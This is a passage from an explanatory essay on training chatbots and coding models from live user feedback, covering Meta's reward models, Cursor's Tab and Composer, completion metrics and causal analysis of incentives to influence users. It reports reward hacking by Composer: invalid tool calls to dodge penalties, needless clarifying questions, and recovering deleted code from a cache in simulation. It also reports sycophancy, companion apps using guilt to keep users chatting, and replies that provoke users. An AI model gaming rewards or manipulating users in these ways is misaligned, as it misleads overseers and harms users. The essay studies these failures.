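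Six of the eight versions raised both measures, and some of the gains are large, but not all of the gains came from training on feedback. Versions 9 and 10 introduced image generation, which Nie and colleagues credit with much of the increase in breadth.

### What went wrong with version 12

Version 12 had the highest user-traffic win rate of any version, but depth fell by 2.9 percent and breadth barely changed. Nie and colleagues conclude that training had pushed the model towards responses unlike those the reward model had learned from, which made its scores unreliable. The internal reward model's scores were a warning sign, because it rated the new version's responses below the old version's more often than not.

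The team then set a limit of 65 percent on win rates, with 60 percent as the ideal. The evidence for that exact limit is weak, because versions 11 and 14 both exceeded it on user traffic and still produced some of the biggest gains. Disagreement between the two reward models fits the results better. The gap was 27 points for version 12, 11 points for version 14 and 3 points for version 11. However, only one version clearly failed, and its fall in depth was barely outside the margin of error.

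The reward model behind the 70.7 percent figure was trained on annotators' choices, although the conversations came from users. The failure is therefore evidence about optimizing too hard against any learned reward, not specifically one that predicts users' reactions.

Reward models also go out of date as the chatbot and its users change. One trained on data up to September 2024 predicted annotators' choices in later batches of logged conversations only 56 to 58 percent of the time. For conversations that annotators held with the chatbot themselves, it was right 50 to 51 percent of the time, about the same as guessing. Regular retraining and recent prompts both help. In one A/B test, training on prompts from the latest version's traffic produced 10.6 percent more depth than training on prompts from earlier versions.

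The team also monitored superficial habits, such as long answers and emojis, and removed some comparisons in which one answer showed these habits far more than the other. Removing comparisons doesn't address every source of these habits. In one experiment, they deleted all emojis before the reward model scored a response, so emojis could not raise the score. The average number per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy imitated emojis already in the conversation.

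### Ranking samples instead of training on reactions

In a small study, the models that predicted continued conversations and thumbs-ups largely agreed with the preference model about which versions were better, but Nie and colleagues judged them unsuitable as direct rewards for reinforcement learning.

The first concerns delayed feedback. Users often leave a clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the concrete answer that follows. The thumbs-up model therefore favoured long answers over questions, even when a question had made the good answer possible. Thumbs-ups also cluster at the end of conversations, alongside thanks and good wishes, as hearts do on Meta AI. The team links this pattern to the flattery that appeared in ChatGPT after an update in April 2025.

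As with copying, reactions are more common in some activities than others, so a model can predict them fairly well from the type of conversation, such as romantic role-play, without evaluating the response. The signal models also relied too heavily on the user's mood in earlier turns. Even when training compares only responses to the same prompt, a reward model that has learned mainly to recognise contexts gives little help in ranking them, and a policy might still earn higher reward by steering the chat towards romance.

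The team kept two of the signals, continued conversation and thumbs-ups, for a more limited use, *rejection sampling*. For each prompt from recent traffic, a model writes several responses and the reward models rank them. If the best response scores above a threshold, it goes into a set of examples that the next version learns to imitate. The preference model determines most of the ranking, and the predicted reactions provide additional scores.

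This limits how quickly a bad habit can spread. If a model adds an unnecessary goodbye to 0.7 percent of its responses, and responses with goodbyes always rank first, choosing the best of four raises the rate to at most 2.8 percent in one round. Repeated rounds can compound the effect. This can also happen in Han and colleagues' training, which selects the best of four responses over thousands of steps. In *CharacterFlywheel*, the team retrains the reward models and tests each version on users before starting the next cycle.

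### Ending a chat or prolonging it

Users tend to send hearts when a conversation closes, so training on hearts produced farewells and fewer questions. Training on whether the user will send another message gives a model the opposite incentive, because a goodbye would usually score badly. On the Chai app, Irvine and colleagues found that conversations became longer as their reward model learned from more logged data, with a gain of about 50 percent at 24 million examples.

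The clearest comparison comes from BlenderBot, an earlier Meta chatbot. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) trained several reward models on the same logs, each to predict a different signal, and used them to choose among twenty candidate replies. When they chose replies likely to get any response, the share of controversial messages rose from 17 to 24.5 percent and the share of unfriendly ones from 9 to 12.5 percent. They suggest that provoking people is one way to get an answer. When they chose replies likely to draw a joyful message of at least five words, both shares fell instead, to 8.5 and 6 percent.

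Human judges liked the replies chosen for joy significantly better than the original chatbot's, but they liked those chosen for continuation no better. Replies chosen for either signal also contained more questions, unlike those from the heart-trained versions of Meta AI. A user can leave a heart without writing anything, but the joy signal requires the user to write back. The choice of signal doesn't explain the whole increase in questions, though, because choosing the most probable candidate also increased them.

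A continuation reward might also encourage romantic talk and chatbots' misrepresentation of their own sentience. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) reports that the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, and more than 50 percent longer after the chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. These are correlations, and people who want a long romantic chat may raise the subject themselves.

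De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how popular companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 37 percent of 1,200 farewells, the app tried to keep the user in the conversation, for example by making them feel guilty or hinting that it had more to tell them. In experiments with 3,300 adults, such messages increased activity after the goodbye by a factor of up to fourteen. Curiosity and anger explained the effect better than enjoyment did, and the tactics also made people more inclined to abandon the app. These tactics are the opposite of Meta AI's farewell habit, but the study doesn't show whether they came from training on continued conversations or from deliberate design.

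In *CharacterFlywheel*, the reinforcement learning step doesn't directly reward keeping users chatting, but people still judge success by how much users chat. Annotators choose the more engaging response, and A/B tests favour versions that increase users' activity.

### The case for learning from users

Developers have good reasons to look beyond paid annotators. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* that annotators judge isolated requests in an artificial setting, while users react to answers they needed. One set of annotation guidelines also can't satisfy all users, because they want different things. The researchers estimated that among 5,000 people in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, 50 percent preferred fuller answers and 36 percent concise ones.

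Paid annotators' labels are noisy too. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the most inconsistent annotators from existing data changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 percent of prompts. Meta's annotators often disagreed about which response was more engaging. Nie and colleagues had three people judge each pair of responses. A trained preference model matched unanimous choices 71 percent of the time, but matched a randomly selected annotator's choice 60 percent of the time.

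The case for user feedback is strongest when people write what is wrong. Jin and colleagues found that users retry a request with a correction or clarification in 26.5 percent of WildChat messages and express praise in only 1.25 percent. Their method has a model revise its answer using the user's comment, then trains it to prefer the revision. When the comments came from simulated users who pointed to the faulty step in a maths solution, average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8 percent.

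Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, tested the value of such comments by planting errors in good answers and asking models to improve the answers. A small model fixed 78 percent of the errors when it received a simulated user's comment and 43 percent when it didn't. A larger model fixed 96 percent with the comment and 86 percent without it. Comments also helped both models in real conversations, but there the automatic check of whether a problem was fixed agreed only weakly with human readers.

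This complicates the earlier finding by Liu, Zhang and Choi that training on users' complaints helped little on harder tests. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that automatic judges can miss the benefit. In real conversations where, according to that check, only the larger model's revision with feedback had fixed the problem, a separate AI judge preferred the fixed answer just 34 percent of the time.

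A heart or a further message is less informative than a written correction, but users' behaviour can still reveal mistakes that a reward model misses. The preference model trained on annotators' judgments rated version 12 a clear improvement, but Meta learned from users' behaviour that it was not.

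## Training directly on accepted and rejected code

Meta's character team judged its models of users' reactions too unreliable to use as direct rewards. The company behind the code editor Cursor does train on live reactions, in a product where they arrive within seconds. Its autocomplete model, Tab, predicts the programmer's next edit and handles more than 400 million requests a day. In 2025 Cursor trained it on which suggestions people accept, with no reward model in between. This is unusual. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey, finds that reinforcement learning for code completion mostly rewards similarity to existing code, or preferences derived from it, because an unfinished line is hard to test by running it. (Cursor took the name Grok Build in November 2026, as reported by Bonifacic (2026), in *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*.)

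### The 25 percent threshold

Sometimes the code on the screen doesn't contain enough information to predict what the programmer will do next, and it is best to suggest nothing. GitHub Copilot originally handled this with a separate filter. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2022 analysis that found the filter used eleven features, including the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion. The filter blocked any suggestion that scored below 15 percent. Cursor wanted the model to learn when to suggest nothing, so it built that choice into the reward.

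In the simple version that Jackson and colleagues describe, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25.

The expected reward is positive exactly when *p* is above 25 percent. Any other threshold *c* works the same way, with a reward of 1 − *c* for acceptance and −*c* for rejection. The model only has to learn which suggestions are above the threshold and which are below it, without outputting an estimate of *p*.

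In the earlier example, 40 percent of programmers accept a short closing line and 20 percent accept a whole function. Showing the line earns an average reward of 0.15, while showing the function earns -0.05. A model trained on this reward would never show the function, however much time the function could save. Cursor's production reward also accounts for a suggestion's size and the chance to make further suggestions elsewhere in the code, so it may give long suggestions a higher reward.

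### Why the data has to be fresh

Cursor updates the model with a *policy gradient* method. For each suggestion it has shown, the training program works out how to change the model's weights to make that suggestion more likely, and multiplies the change by the reward. An accepted suggestion therefore moves the weights towards making it again, and a rejected one moves them a third as far in the opposite direction. Averaged over many suggestions, these changes give the direction that raises the average reward *J* most steeply:

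∇*J* = E[*r*(*x*, *y*) ∇ log π(*y* | *x*)].

The average E is taken over the suggestions that the current model would make. After an update, logs from the previous version contain too many of the suggestions that have become less likely and too few of those that have become more likely. Cursor therefore needs on-policy data, which comes from the current model. It releases each new version to users, collects their reactions and computes the next update. This cycle takes one and a half to two hours.

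Fresh data doesn't solve every problem. Suppose the model shows a certain suggestion with probability *s* and otherwise shows nothing. Its average reward is *s*(*p* − 0.25), and the gradient with respect to the log-odds of showing the suggestion is

*s*(1 − *s*)(*p* − 0.25).

The last factor sets the gradient's direction, as intended, but the gradient shrinks towards zero as *s* does, because a suggestion that the model rarely shows produces little feedback. If the model wrongly learns to show a type of suggestion rarely, it will be slow to correct the mistake.

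### Better suggestions or fewer of them?

Cursor reports that its new Tab model makes 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one and has a 28 percent higher acceptance rate. If both figures use the same baseline, programmers accept 0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01 times as many suggestions as before, so they accept about the same number with fewer interruptions. For example, if the old acceptance rate was 30 percent, programmers rejected 700 of every 1,000 suggestions. In the same situations, the new model would make 790 suggestions, and programmers would reject about 487.

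A filter could have achieved almost the same result without improving any suggestions. Removing 21 percent of suggestions raises the acceptance rate by 27 percent if nobody would have accepted the removed ones. Real filters make mistakes, but an older study suggests they can come close. In *When to Show a Suggestion?*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2024) used 168,807 Copilot suggestions shown to 535 programmers at Microsoft to train a model to predict acceptance. By their figures, it could hide 25 percent of suggestions, about 95 percent of which the programmers had rejected. That would raise the acceptance rate by about 26 percent, but it would also hide about 6 percent of the accepted suggestions.

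A stricter filter shows how misleading the acceptance rate can be. It would hide 529 of every 1,000 suggestions, including 46 of the 225 that programmers had accepted. Programmers had accepted 179 of the remaining 471, or 38 percent, compared with 22.5 percent without the filter. (Mozannar and colleagues calculated 45.6 percent, which they expected to be an overestimate.) The acceptance rate would rise by more than two-thirds, even though programmers would get a fifth fewer of the suggestions they want.

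GitHub has published comparable figures for three 2025 releases of its next edit suggestions, a Copilot feature similar to Tab. The last column is the product of the other two.

| Release | Suggestions shown | Acceptance rate | Accepted suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor Tab | −21% | +28% | +1% |
| GitHub, April | +17.9% | +10.0% | +30% |
| GitHub, May | −18.8% | +23.2% | 0% |
| GitHub, November | −24.5% | +26.5% | −4% |

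The May and November releases look like Cursor's, but the April release raised both the number of suggestions and the share that people accepted, which filtering alone can't do. The April model must have made new suggestions that people wanted, although some may have been easy ones. Judged by acceptance rate alone, the April release would be the weakest of the four.

GitHub trained these models using grades from a large reasoning model, not records of whether developers accepted suggestions in live use. It made the May release suggest code less often because some developers had complained of too many suggestions, but others wanted more, and a single threshold can't satisfy both groups.

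### What an interruption costs

The right threshold depends on how much time a suggestion can save. Mozannar and colleagues compare the time a programmer spends with and without it. Checking a suggestion always takes time, whereas the saving comes only if the programmer accepts it. If we ignore the delay in generating it, showing a suggestion saves time on average when

*p* > checking time / (writing time − editing time).

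If a line takes 5 seconds to check, 30 seconds to write by hand and 10 seconds to tidy up after accepting, the threshold is 5/(30 − 10), or 25 percent. A function that takes 30 seconds to check, 10 minutes to write and 1 minute to tidy up has a threshold of under 6 percent. On these figures, the function that 20 percent of programmers accept is well worth showing.

Developers can't easily use this formula, because the times are hard to predict. The best model that Mozannar and colleagues built for checking time explained only 13 percent of the variation, so they predicted acceptance instead. But acceptance also depends on things that aren't in the log, such as whether the programmer is looking for a suggestion. In a smaller study, 21 programmers reviewed their sessions and labelled what they had been doing at each moment, such as thinking or reading documentation. Adding those labels raised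 the accuracy of predicted acceptances from 62 to 84 percent.

In *Sequential Decision-Making for Inline Text Autocomplete*, Chitnis, Yang and Geramifard (2024) tested a time-based reward for ordinary typing. It has the same three cases as Cursor's, but the size of each reward depends on the length of the suggestion and on estimates of reading and typing speed. Under their default settings, a ten-character suggestion is worth showing if its chance of acceptance is above about 9 percent. In simulations with an ideal user, they found no evidence that reinforcement learning with this reward made typing faster than a fixed confidence threshold did. They concluded that satisfaction and convenience, which a time-based reward doesn't measure, may matter more than speed.

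### What acceptance rates measure

GitHub had some evidence for relying on acceptance in Copilot's early years. In the 2022 Copilot study, Ziegler and colleagues found that acceptance rate predicted developers' self-reported productivity better than any other usage measure they tested. *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* later described this correlation as strong, although it is weak. In 2023, GitHub's *Smarter, more efficient coding* presented a 6 percent relative rise in acceptance as a sign of a better model.

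Like Meta's figures on hearts and retention, the correlation is across people, so it is weak evidence of which of two suggestions is more useful. Ziegler and colleagues found that American users accepted 21.2 percent of suggestions during working hours and 23.5 percent at weekends, mainly because different people were coding at those times. A system that learns from a new two-hour batch each time will therefore draw on a changing mix of users, and some of the changes in its reward will be unrelated to the model.

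Acceptance also favours short suggestions, because the first line of a suggestion is more likely to be right than the whole. Mozannar and colleagues tested this by truncating correct solutions to 164 Python problems at every possible point and ranking the fragments with their acceptance model. When the prompt already contained some code, the top-ranked fragment ended in the first fifth of the solution for more than 60 problems. For at least 40 of those, it was only the first token, which is a word or part of one. The model was trained only on suggestions that Copilot had selected for display, which may explain part of the bias.

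One remedy is to count code instead of key presses. The main measure in *Control Models for In-IDE Code Completion* is the share of all characters entered that came from completions, which doesn't rise when a system splits one suggestion in two. The study also counts a suggestion as cancelled only if the user presses escape, clicks or moves the cursor. A user who keeps typing may not have minded the suggestion.

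### Counting the code that stays

According to GitHub, its 2025 completion model raised the number of characters that users accept and retain by 20 percent, and the acceptance rate by 12 percent. An early version learned to write longer completions padded with comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments. Measuring retention alone might not have revealed this problem, because an unnecessary comment can't break a program and users have no urgent need to delete it.

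In the Copilot survey, retention showed no correlation with productivity when it was measured only among accepted suggestions. Ziegler and colleagues also calculated the share of all shown suggestions that developers accepted and kept for ten minutes with at most minor edits. That share correlated with productivity at 0.22, compared with 0.24 for acceptance.

More recent data shows how often developers abandon code they have accepted. Liang, Bairathi and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Developers Edit AI-Generated Code*, traced 5,831 accepted completions from 1,141 developers and found that the developers abandoned 31 percent of them within fifteen minutes. Most completions ended up either almost intact or gone, so a label of kept or deleted would capture much of what happened. The sample includes only completions whose later edits the researchers could trace, so the rate for all accepted code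 may differ.

Retention figures vary widely between studies. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, reanalysed short programming tasks from a laboratory study and found that 14 percent of accepted completions were intact at the end, while participants had discarded 62 percent. In *On the Prospects of Dynamic LLM Conversations in Software Development* (2026), participants eventually changed 74 percent of the generated code they added to their projects. Measurement choices "decide the verdict", according to the subtitle of *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). A developer who trains on retention has to choose how long to wait and how much editing to allow. Waiting longer catches more mistakes, but it also picks up changes unrelated to quality and slows on-policy training.

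Retention is probably better evidence of quality in code than elsewhere. Davalos and Zhang found that writers using an AI tool kept 93 percent of the characters it inserted. One explanation is that writers can leave a mediocre sentence in place, whereas faulty code fails when it runs. The writers and programmers also differed in other ways, including the length of the suggestions they saw.

In *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), Tencent trained a completion model on the code that programmers left in place. The system records the code before and after the cursor when a completion is requested, then waits until the programmer moves to another file or changes that surrounding code. It treats whatever is now between the two recorded parts as the correct answer to the original request, whether the programmer accepted a suggestion, edited one or typed everything by hand. A second language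 model trims the answer to a single step, and the completion model learns to reproduce it, so it trains on an example of what it should have written, which a reward can't provide.

Some examples leave the gap empty to teach the model when not to suggest code. The team found that, with 50,000 examples, one empty example for every ten others worked best. Too many empty examples made the model less likely to suggest anything.

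Over five months, the acceptance rate among Tencent's own developers rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent, a relative increase of 39 percent. The share of code written by the model rose from 35.2 to 38.3 percent, a relative increase of only 9 percent. If developers wrote the same amount of code overall, the model must have made fewer suggestions, or people must have accepted shorter ones. Dong and colleagues call their measures "un-gamifiable", but Ziegler and colleagues had shown how splitting suggestions would inflate acceptance. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that the code a programmer leaves behind may be a quick fix rather than a good solution.

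### Training a coding agent every five hours

In 2026 Cursor extended live training from Tab to Composer, an agent that edits files and runs commands in response to written requests. Composer learns mostly in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that engineers can simulate a computer far more accurately than the person using it. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens of real interactions, turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model, tests it and releases it. The cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or close to it. The rewards are so noisy that each update needs a large batch.

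In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in the code 2.28 percent more often, and users sent 3.13 percent fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. Both improvements are small, and Cursor gives no margins of error. Response time also fell by 10.3 percent, which could have made users happier even if the edits were no better.

The first figure, like Tab's acceptance rate, can rise while the user gets fewer useful edits. Suppose an agent makes 100 edits and 70 of them last. If it skips the 20 riskiest, 10 of which would have lasted, then 60 of the remaining 80 last. The rate rises from 70 to 75 percent, but the user has ten fewer useful edits. During live training, Composer learned to avoid risky edits in two ways.

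Composer works by issuing *tool calls*, commands to read a file or run a program. Cursor's training system originally discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because discarded examples were never penalized. If the reward were 1 for success and −1 for failure, attempting a task with a 30 percent chance of success would earn −0.4 on average, while an invalid call would earn 0. Tab's designers had deliberately given silence a reward of zero, but here the data pipeline created the same option by accident. Cursor fixed this by including invalid calls as negative examples.

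Composer also learned to ask unnecessary questions. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could avoid a penalty for bad code by asking for clarification instead of attempting a risky edit. Cursor does want questions when a request is ambiguous, but because of a quirk in the reward, asking never became the worse choice, however rarely the model edited. Engineers monitoring the model saw its rate of editing begin to fall steeply and changed the reward to stabilise it. The heart-trained versions of Meta AI, by contrast, had asked fewer questions.

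### Do real users expose reward hacking?

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from logging to reward can contain a flaw. But they argue that it also makes cheating harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users object when their work isn't done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

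Cursor's simulated training offers some support for this. In some of Composer 2.5's training tasks, described in Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, an agent removes a feature from a working program and the model has to rebuild it. In one case the model recovered a deleted function's signature from a leftover cache file. A user who asks for a new feature has no deleted version to recover, so live training wouldn't reward this trick. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Cursor's research lead Federico Cassano says that models can sometimes tell a simulated environment from a real one, and try tricks in the simulation to get a better reward.

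Cursor's engineers found the simulated hacks with automated monitoring tools. During the simulated training described in Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), they also noticed the model writing long passages of reasoning in code comments, and they added rewards to correct such habits. Monitoring also revealed the problem with the clarifying questions. Users whose tasks ended in a broken tool call had reason to be annoyed, but the system had discarded those examples, and users' objections can correct a model only if they reach the reward or an engineer.

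Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward truly captures what users want, then raising it improves the model by definition. The two hacks show that Composer's reward didn't always capture this. Users notice faults like those quickly, but a security flaw in code that otherwise works may stay in a project for months, and a reward based on persistence would count that code as a success. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* cites studies in which AI-generated code frequently introduced vulnerabilities, although one study it cites found such code no worse than human code in this respect.

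## How maximising feedback turns user actions into the objective

Cursor's simple reward for Tab assigns values to what programmers do (0.75 for accepting a suggestion, −0.25 for rejecting one, and 0 when no suggestion is shown), whether or not the code works. Other feedback systems also assign values to user actions, but usually nobody chose those values. They come from how often people leave feedback after each action.

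### From a noisy signal to a utility function

Suppose a chatbot in situation *x* gives the advice *y*. The user then takes some action *a*, such as following the advice, writing back to argue with it, or leaving. Let *P*(*a* | *x*, *y*) be the chance of each action, and *u*(*x*, *a*) the average reward that the company logs when that action occurs. Assume for now that the output affects the signal only through what the user does, so a followed recommendation earns the same average reward however the chatbot worded it. The expected reward of an output is then

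*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *P*(*a* | *x*, *y*) · *u*(*x*, *a*).

Decision theorists use the same formula for expected utility, which weights the value of each outcome by its probability. Here the outcomes are user actions and *u* is the utility function, so the policy that earns the most feedback on average is the one an agent with utility function *u* would choose. This holds however noisy the feedback is, because the formula uses only averages.

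The noise still matters, because it helps to determine *u*. The thumbs-up formula is the case with two actions, where *u* is *h* for following the advice and *f* for not following it. With only two actions, any *h* larger than *f* ranks the answers in the same order. With three or more, the sizes matter too. Suppose people give a thumbs-up 30 percent of the time after following the advice, 15 percent after arguing and 5 percent after leaving:

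| | Follow | Argue | Leave | Thumbs-up rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 40% | 10% | 50% | 16% |
| Provocative answer | 30% | 50% | 20% | 17.5% |

Training favours the provocative answer, although fewer people follow its advice. If a user who leaves counts as zero, a user who argues counts 40 percent as much as one who follows the advice. Nobody at the company chose this weight, and a larger log would allow a more precise estimate of it without changing it.

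User benefit does not appear in the formula and affects the reward only through *P*(*a* | *x*, *y*), because people tend to keep code that works and follow advice from a source that has served them well. Training on the action therefore helps users when the responses that make the action more likely also benefit them, but it rewards those responses even when they don't.

### When the wording earns reward directly

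A warm tone can earn a thumbs-up from someone who does exactly what they would have done anyway. To allow for this, let *u*(*x*, *a*) be the average reward for an action after a plainly worded answer, and let *g*(*x*, *y*, *a*) be the extra reward due to the wording of *y*. The expected reward becomes

*r*(*x*, *y*) = Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *P*(*a* | *x*, *y*) · *u*(*x*, *a*) + Σ<sub>*a*</sub> *P*(*a* | *x*, *y*) · *g*(*x*, *y*, *a*).

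Training raises the total through whichever term is easier to increase. In the earlier example of a flattering answer, 40 percent of users followed the advice, and flattery raised *h* from 0.30 to 0.50 and *f* from 0.05 to 0.10. The action term is 0.15, the same as for a plain answer that 40 percent follow. The wording term is 0.4 × 0.20 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.11. To gain as much through users' actions alone, the model would have to raise the share who follow a plain answer from 40 to 84 percent, which is probably harder to learn than flattery.

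The size of the wording term depends on which user action we mean. The term is zero for pressing Tab, because the log records the press itself. It can be large for keeping the code, since programmers might keep two suggestions equally often but press Tab more often for the one that is quicker to read.

### Three ways to raise the reward

Imagine that Tab's model faces two kinds of situation equally often. Programmers accept 40 percent of its suggestions in the easy ones and 10 percent in the hard ones. If it always shows a suggestion, it earns 0.15 on average in the easy situations and −0.15 in the hard ones, or zero overall. Each of these changes would raise the overall average to 0.075:

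- The model writes better suggestions in the hard situations, and acceptance there rises to 25 percent.
- The model shows nothing in the hard situations.
- Programmers get into the habit of accepting suggestions in the hard situations without reading them, and acceptance there rises to 25 percent.

The reward is the same in all three cases, so a company that watches only the reward can't tell whether the model is writing better code, the model is showing fewer suggestions, or users are accepting code carelessly. A count of suggestions shown would reveal the second case, and records of accepted code that users later deleted might reveal the third.

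Training can reinforce an output for changing the user only if the reward comes after the change and is credited to that output. In the simple version of Tab's reward, each suggestion gets credit only for its own acceptance, so it earns nothing for making a programmer less careful next week. A reward for a whole conversation, or for the user returning the next day, gives an early message more chance to earn credit by changing the user's mood or beliefs.

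Live experiments can have the same effect even if the training reward doesn't. If one version gradually makes people more dependent on the app during a test as long as Meta's (one week) or Chai's (thirty days), their activity rises and the company is likely to keep that version. Selection then happens when people read the results and choose between versions of the model.

Changing the user isn't always bad. A coding assistant that explains an unfamiliar library makes its later suggestions easier to judge, and the programmer may accept more of them for good reasons. The expected-reward formula counts those acceptances the same as acceptances from a programmer who has stopped checking.

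### Finding the incentive in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, developed a way to check whether a reward gives a system a reason to change its users. They draw the system as a *causal influence diagram*, a graph in which arrows run from causes to effects. One node is the decision, one or more are the utility the system maximises, and the rest are other facts about the world. An arrow from a node to the decision means the system has that node's information when it decides.

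Their example is a recommender that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The user's original opinions shape the system's model of those opinions, which it uses to choose posts. The posts then affect clicks by two routes:

posts → clicks

posts → influenced opinions → clicks

A recommender can get clicks directly by showing people posts that suit them, which is what its designers want. It can also get clicks by changing the user. Everitt and colleagues suggest that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, so a recommender could get more clicks by first showing posts that stir strong emotions.

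An *instrumental control incentive* exists for a variable if influencing it is a means to more utility. Formally, the incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, the expected utility can differ from what it would be if the decision stayed the same but the variable took the value that some different decision would have given it.

For example, suppose the policy that gets the most clicks shows a user a series of angry political posts, and the user clicks on 35 percent of them. If the user instead held the opinions that a series of apolitical posts would have produced, they might click on only 25 percent of the same political posts. In that case, ten percentage points of the click rate come from the change in opinion. Statisticians call this difference a natural indirect effect.

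Everitt and colleagues prove that a simple test of the graph is enough to show where such an incentive can arise. It can exist for a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the utility. They also propose a redesign, in which the system earns reward for the clicks that a separately trained model of the user predicts, instead of for actual clicks. The test then gives these results:

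| Variable | Reward for actual clicks | Reward for predicted clicks |
|---|---|---|
| User's original opinions | no incentive | no incentive |
| System's model of those opinions | no incentive | no incentive |
| User's opinions after seeing the posts | incentive possible | no incentive |
| The clicks that earn reward | incentive possible | incentive possible |

Posts can change the user's opinions in both designs, but under the redesign those changes no longer affect the reward, so the recommender has no incentive to cause them. It is still rewarded for choosing posts that the model expects the user to click, so it should still recommend content that suits the user.

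The test has limits, some of which Everitt and colleagues point out. A path shows that an incentive is possible, but not how strong it is, and the analysis depends on a correct causal diagram. The definition also leaves out side effects. For example, angry posts can polarise users even when polarisation doesn't affect clicks and there is therefore no incentive to cause it.

For user feedback in general, the test shows a possible incentive to influence the user's action, since the path runs from output to action to reward. Developers want that incentive, because without it the model couldn't learn from the feedback. However, almost every output affects the action through the user's beliefs, trust or mood. These also lie on the path, so the graph doesn't show whether a chatbot informs its users or manipulates them.

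### When the predictor has already learned from influence

The redesign works only if the model of the user predicts what the original user would click. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered that post on its own. In practice, companies usually fit such predictors to past logs. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which Everitt co-wrote, showed that this can bring the problem back.

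Suppose angry posts make people click more on whatever comes next. Feeds with many angry posts then get more clicks in the logs, so a predictor fitted to those logs gives such feeds a high score, and the recommender learns to produce them. If angry posts had no such effect, the recommender wouldn't learn to do this. Its behaviour therefore depends on how its posts change people, although no change in a current user can affect its reward.

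Kenton and colleagues show this dependence by adding a second layer to the diagram, with a node for each variable's *mechanism*, the rule by which the variable responds to its causes. With a predictor fitted to past clicks, an arrow runs from the mechanism of the user's changing opinions to the mechanism of predicted clicks, and another runs from there to the recommender's policy. If the predictor comes from another procedure that isolates the original user, the first arrow is missing. The original diagram is the same in both cases, so it can't show whether the design is safe. They conclude that the graphical test is reliable only when no mechanism outside the decision depends on another.

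Han and colleagues' reward model at Meta predicts heart reactions and was trained on past logs. Earlier versions of the chatbot had already influenced the users in those logs, sometimes over ten turns of conversation. If cheerful replies put people in the mood to leave hearts, they will be associated with hearts in the logs, and the reward model will score cheerful replies highly. The policy can then learn to lift users' moods to get hearts, even if it never interacts with live users during training.

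Offering each post separately removes the influence of earlier posts from the data, but a single post can still change a reader before the click. For example, an alarming headline may create the anxiety that makes someone open the article. A frozen predictor also goes out of date, as Meta found with its character model, and each retraining on new logs brings in whatever influence the latest policy has had on users.

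Analysing the policy separately from the reward model can lead to a similar mistake. Kenton and colleagues discuss *actor-critic* systems, in which a critic learns to predict the true reward and an actor chooses whatever the critic scores most highly. Together they influence the world, because the critic learns which actions lead to reward and the actor follows its scores. A diagram that leaves out the actor's role as a decision-maker makes the system seem to have no reason to do this. A policy and a reward model that a company keeps retraining on users' reactions are close to this arrangement.

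### What it means to act as if user actions had value

Kenton and colleagues also offer a precise test for goal-directed behaviour. A system counts as an agent if it would change its policy when its actions had different effects. Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares on an icy floor. The mouse moves in the direction it chose 75 percent of the time and slides the opposite way otherwise. The cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time, so a mouse that chooses right gets it 70 percent of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slid the wrong way 75 percent of the time, a mouse with enough practice would learn to choose left.

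The same test separates what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of getting cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, because it valued its position only as a means to the cheese.

We can apply this test to an autocomplete model that a company keeps retraining on Tab presses. If programmers began to accept different suggestions, retraining would change what the model suggests. If accepted code became less useful but people went on accepting it, retraining would not change the suggestions. If the log stopped recording Tab presses, the model would no longer adapt to what programmers accept.

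By this test, the system values the logged reward for its own sake and acceptance as a means to it, and doesn't value the usefulness of the code at all. "It acts as if it valued user actions" is shorthand for saying that, as long as the log tracks those actions, the system changes its outputs to make the rewarded actions more likely.

The system here includes the training process. Kenton and colleagues compare a trained policy to a thermostat. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat keeps operating as before, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. Similarly, a policy with fixed weights usually can't adapt when the consequences of its actions change, but the process that trains it can. Cursor's five-hour training cycle is therefore more goal-directed in this sense than any single version of Composer.

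Composer showed this adaptation when it learned to issue broken tool calls because they carried no penalty. But training moves in small steps towards higher reward and can miss better strategies, such as suggestions that the current model rarely shows. The proofs in *Discovering Agents* assume instead that an agent finds the best policy in every situation.

### Reward can shape a policy without becoming its goal

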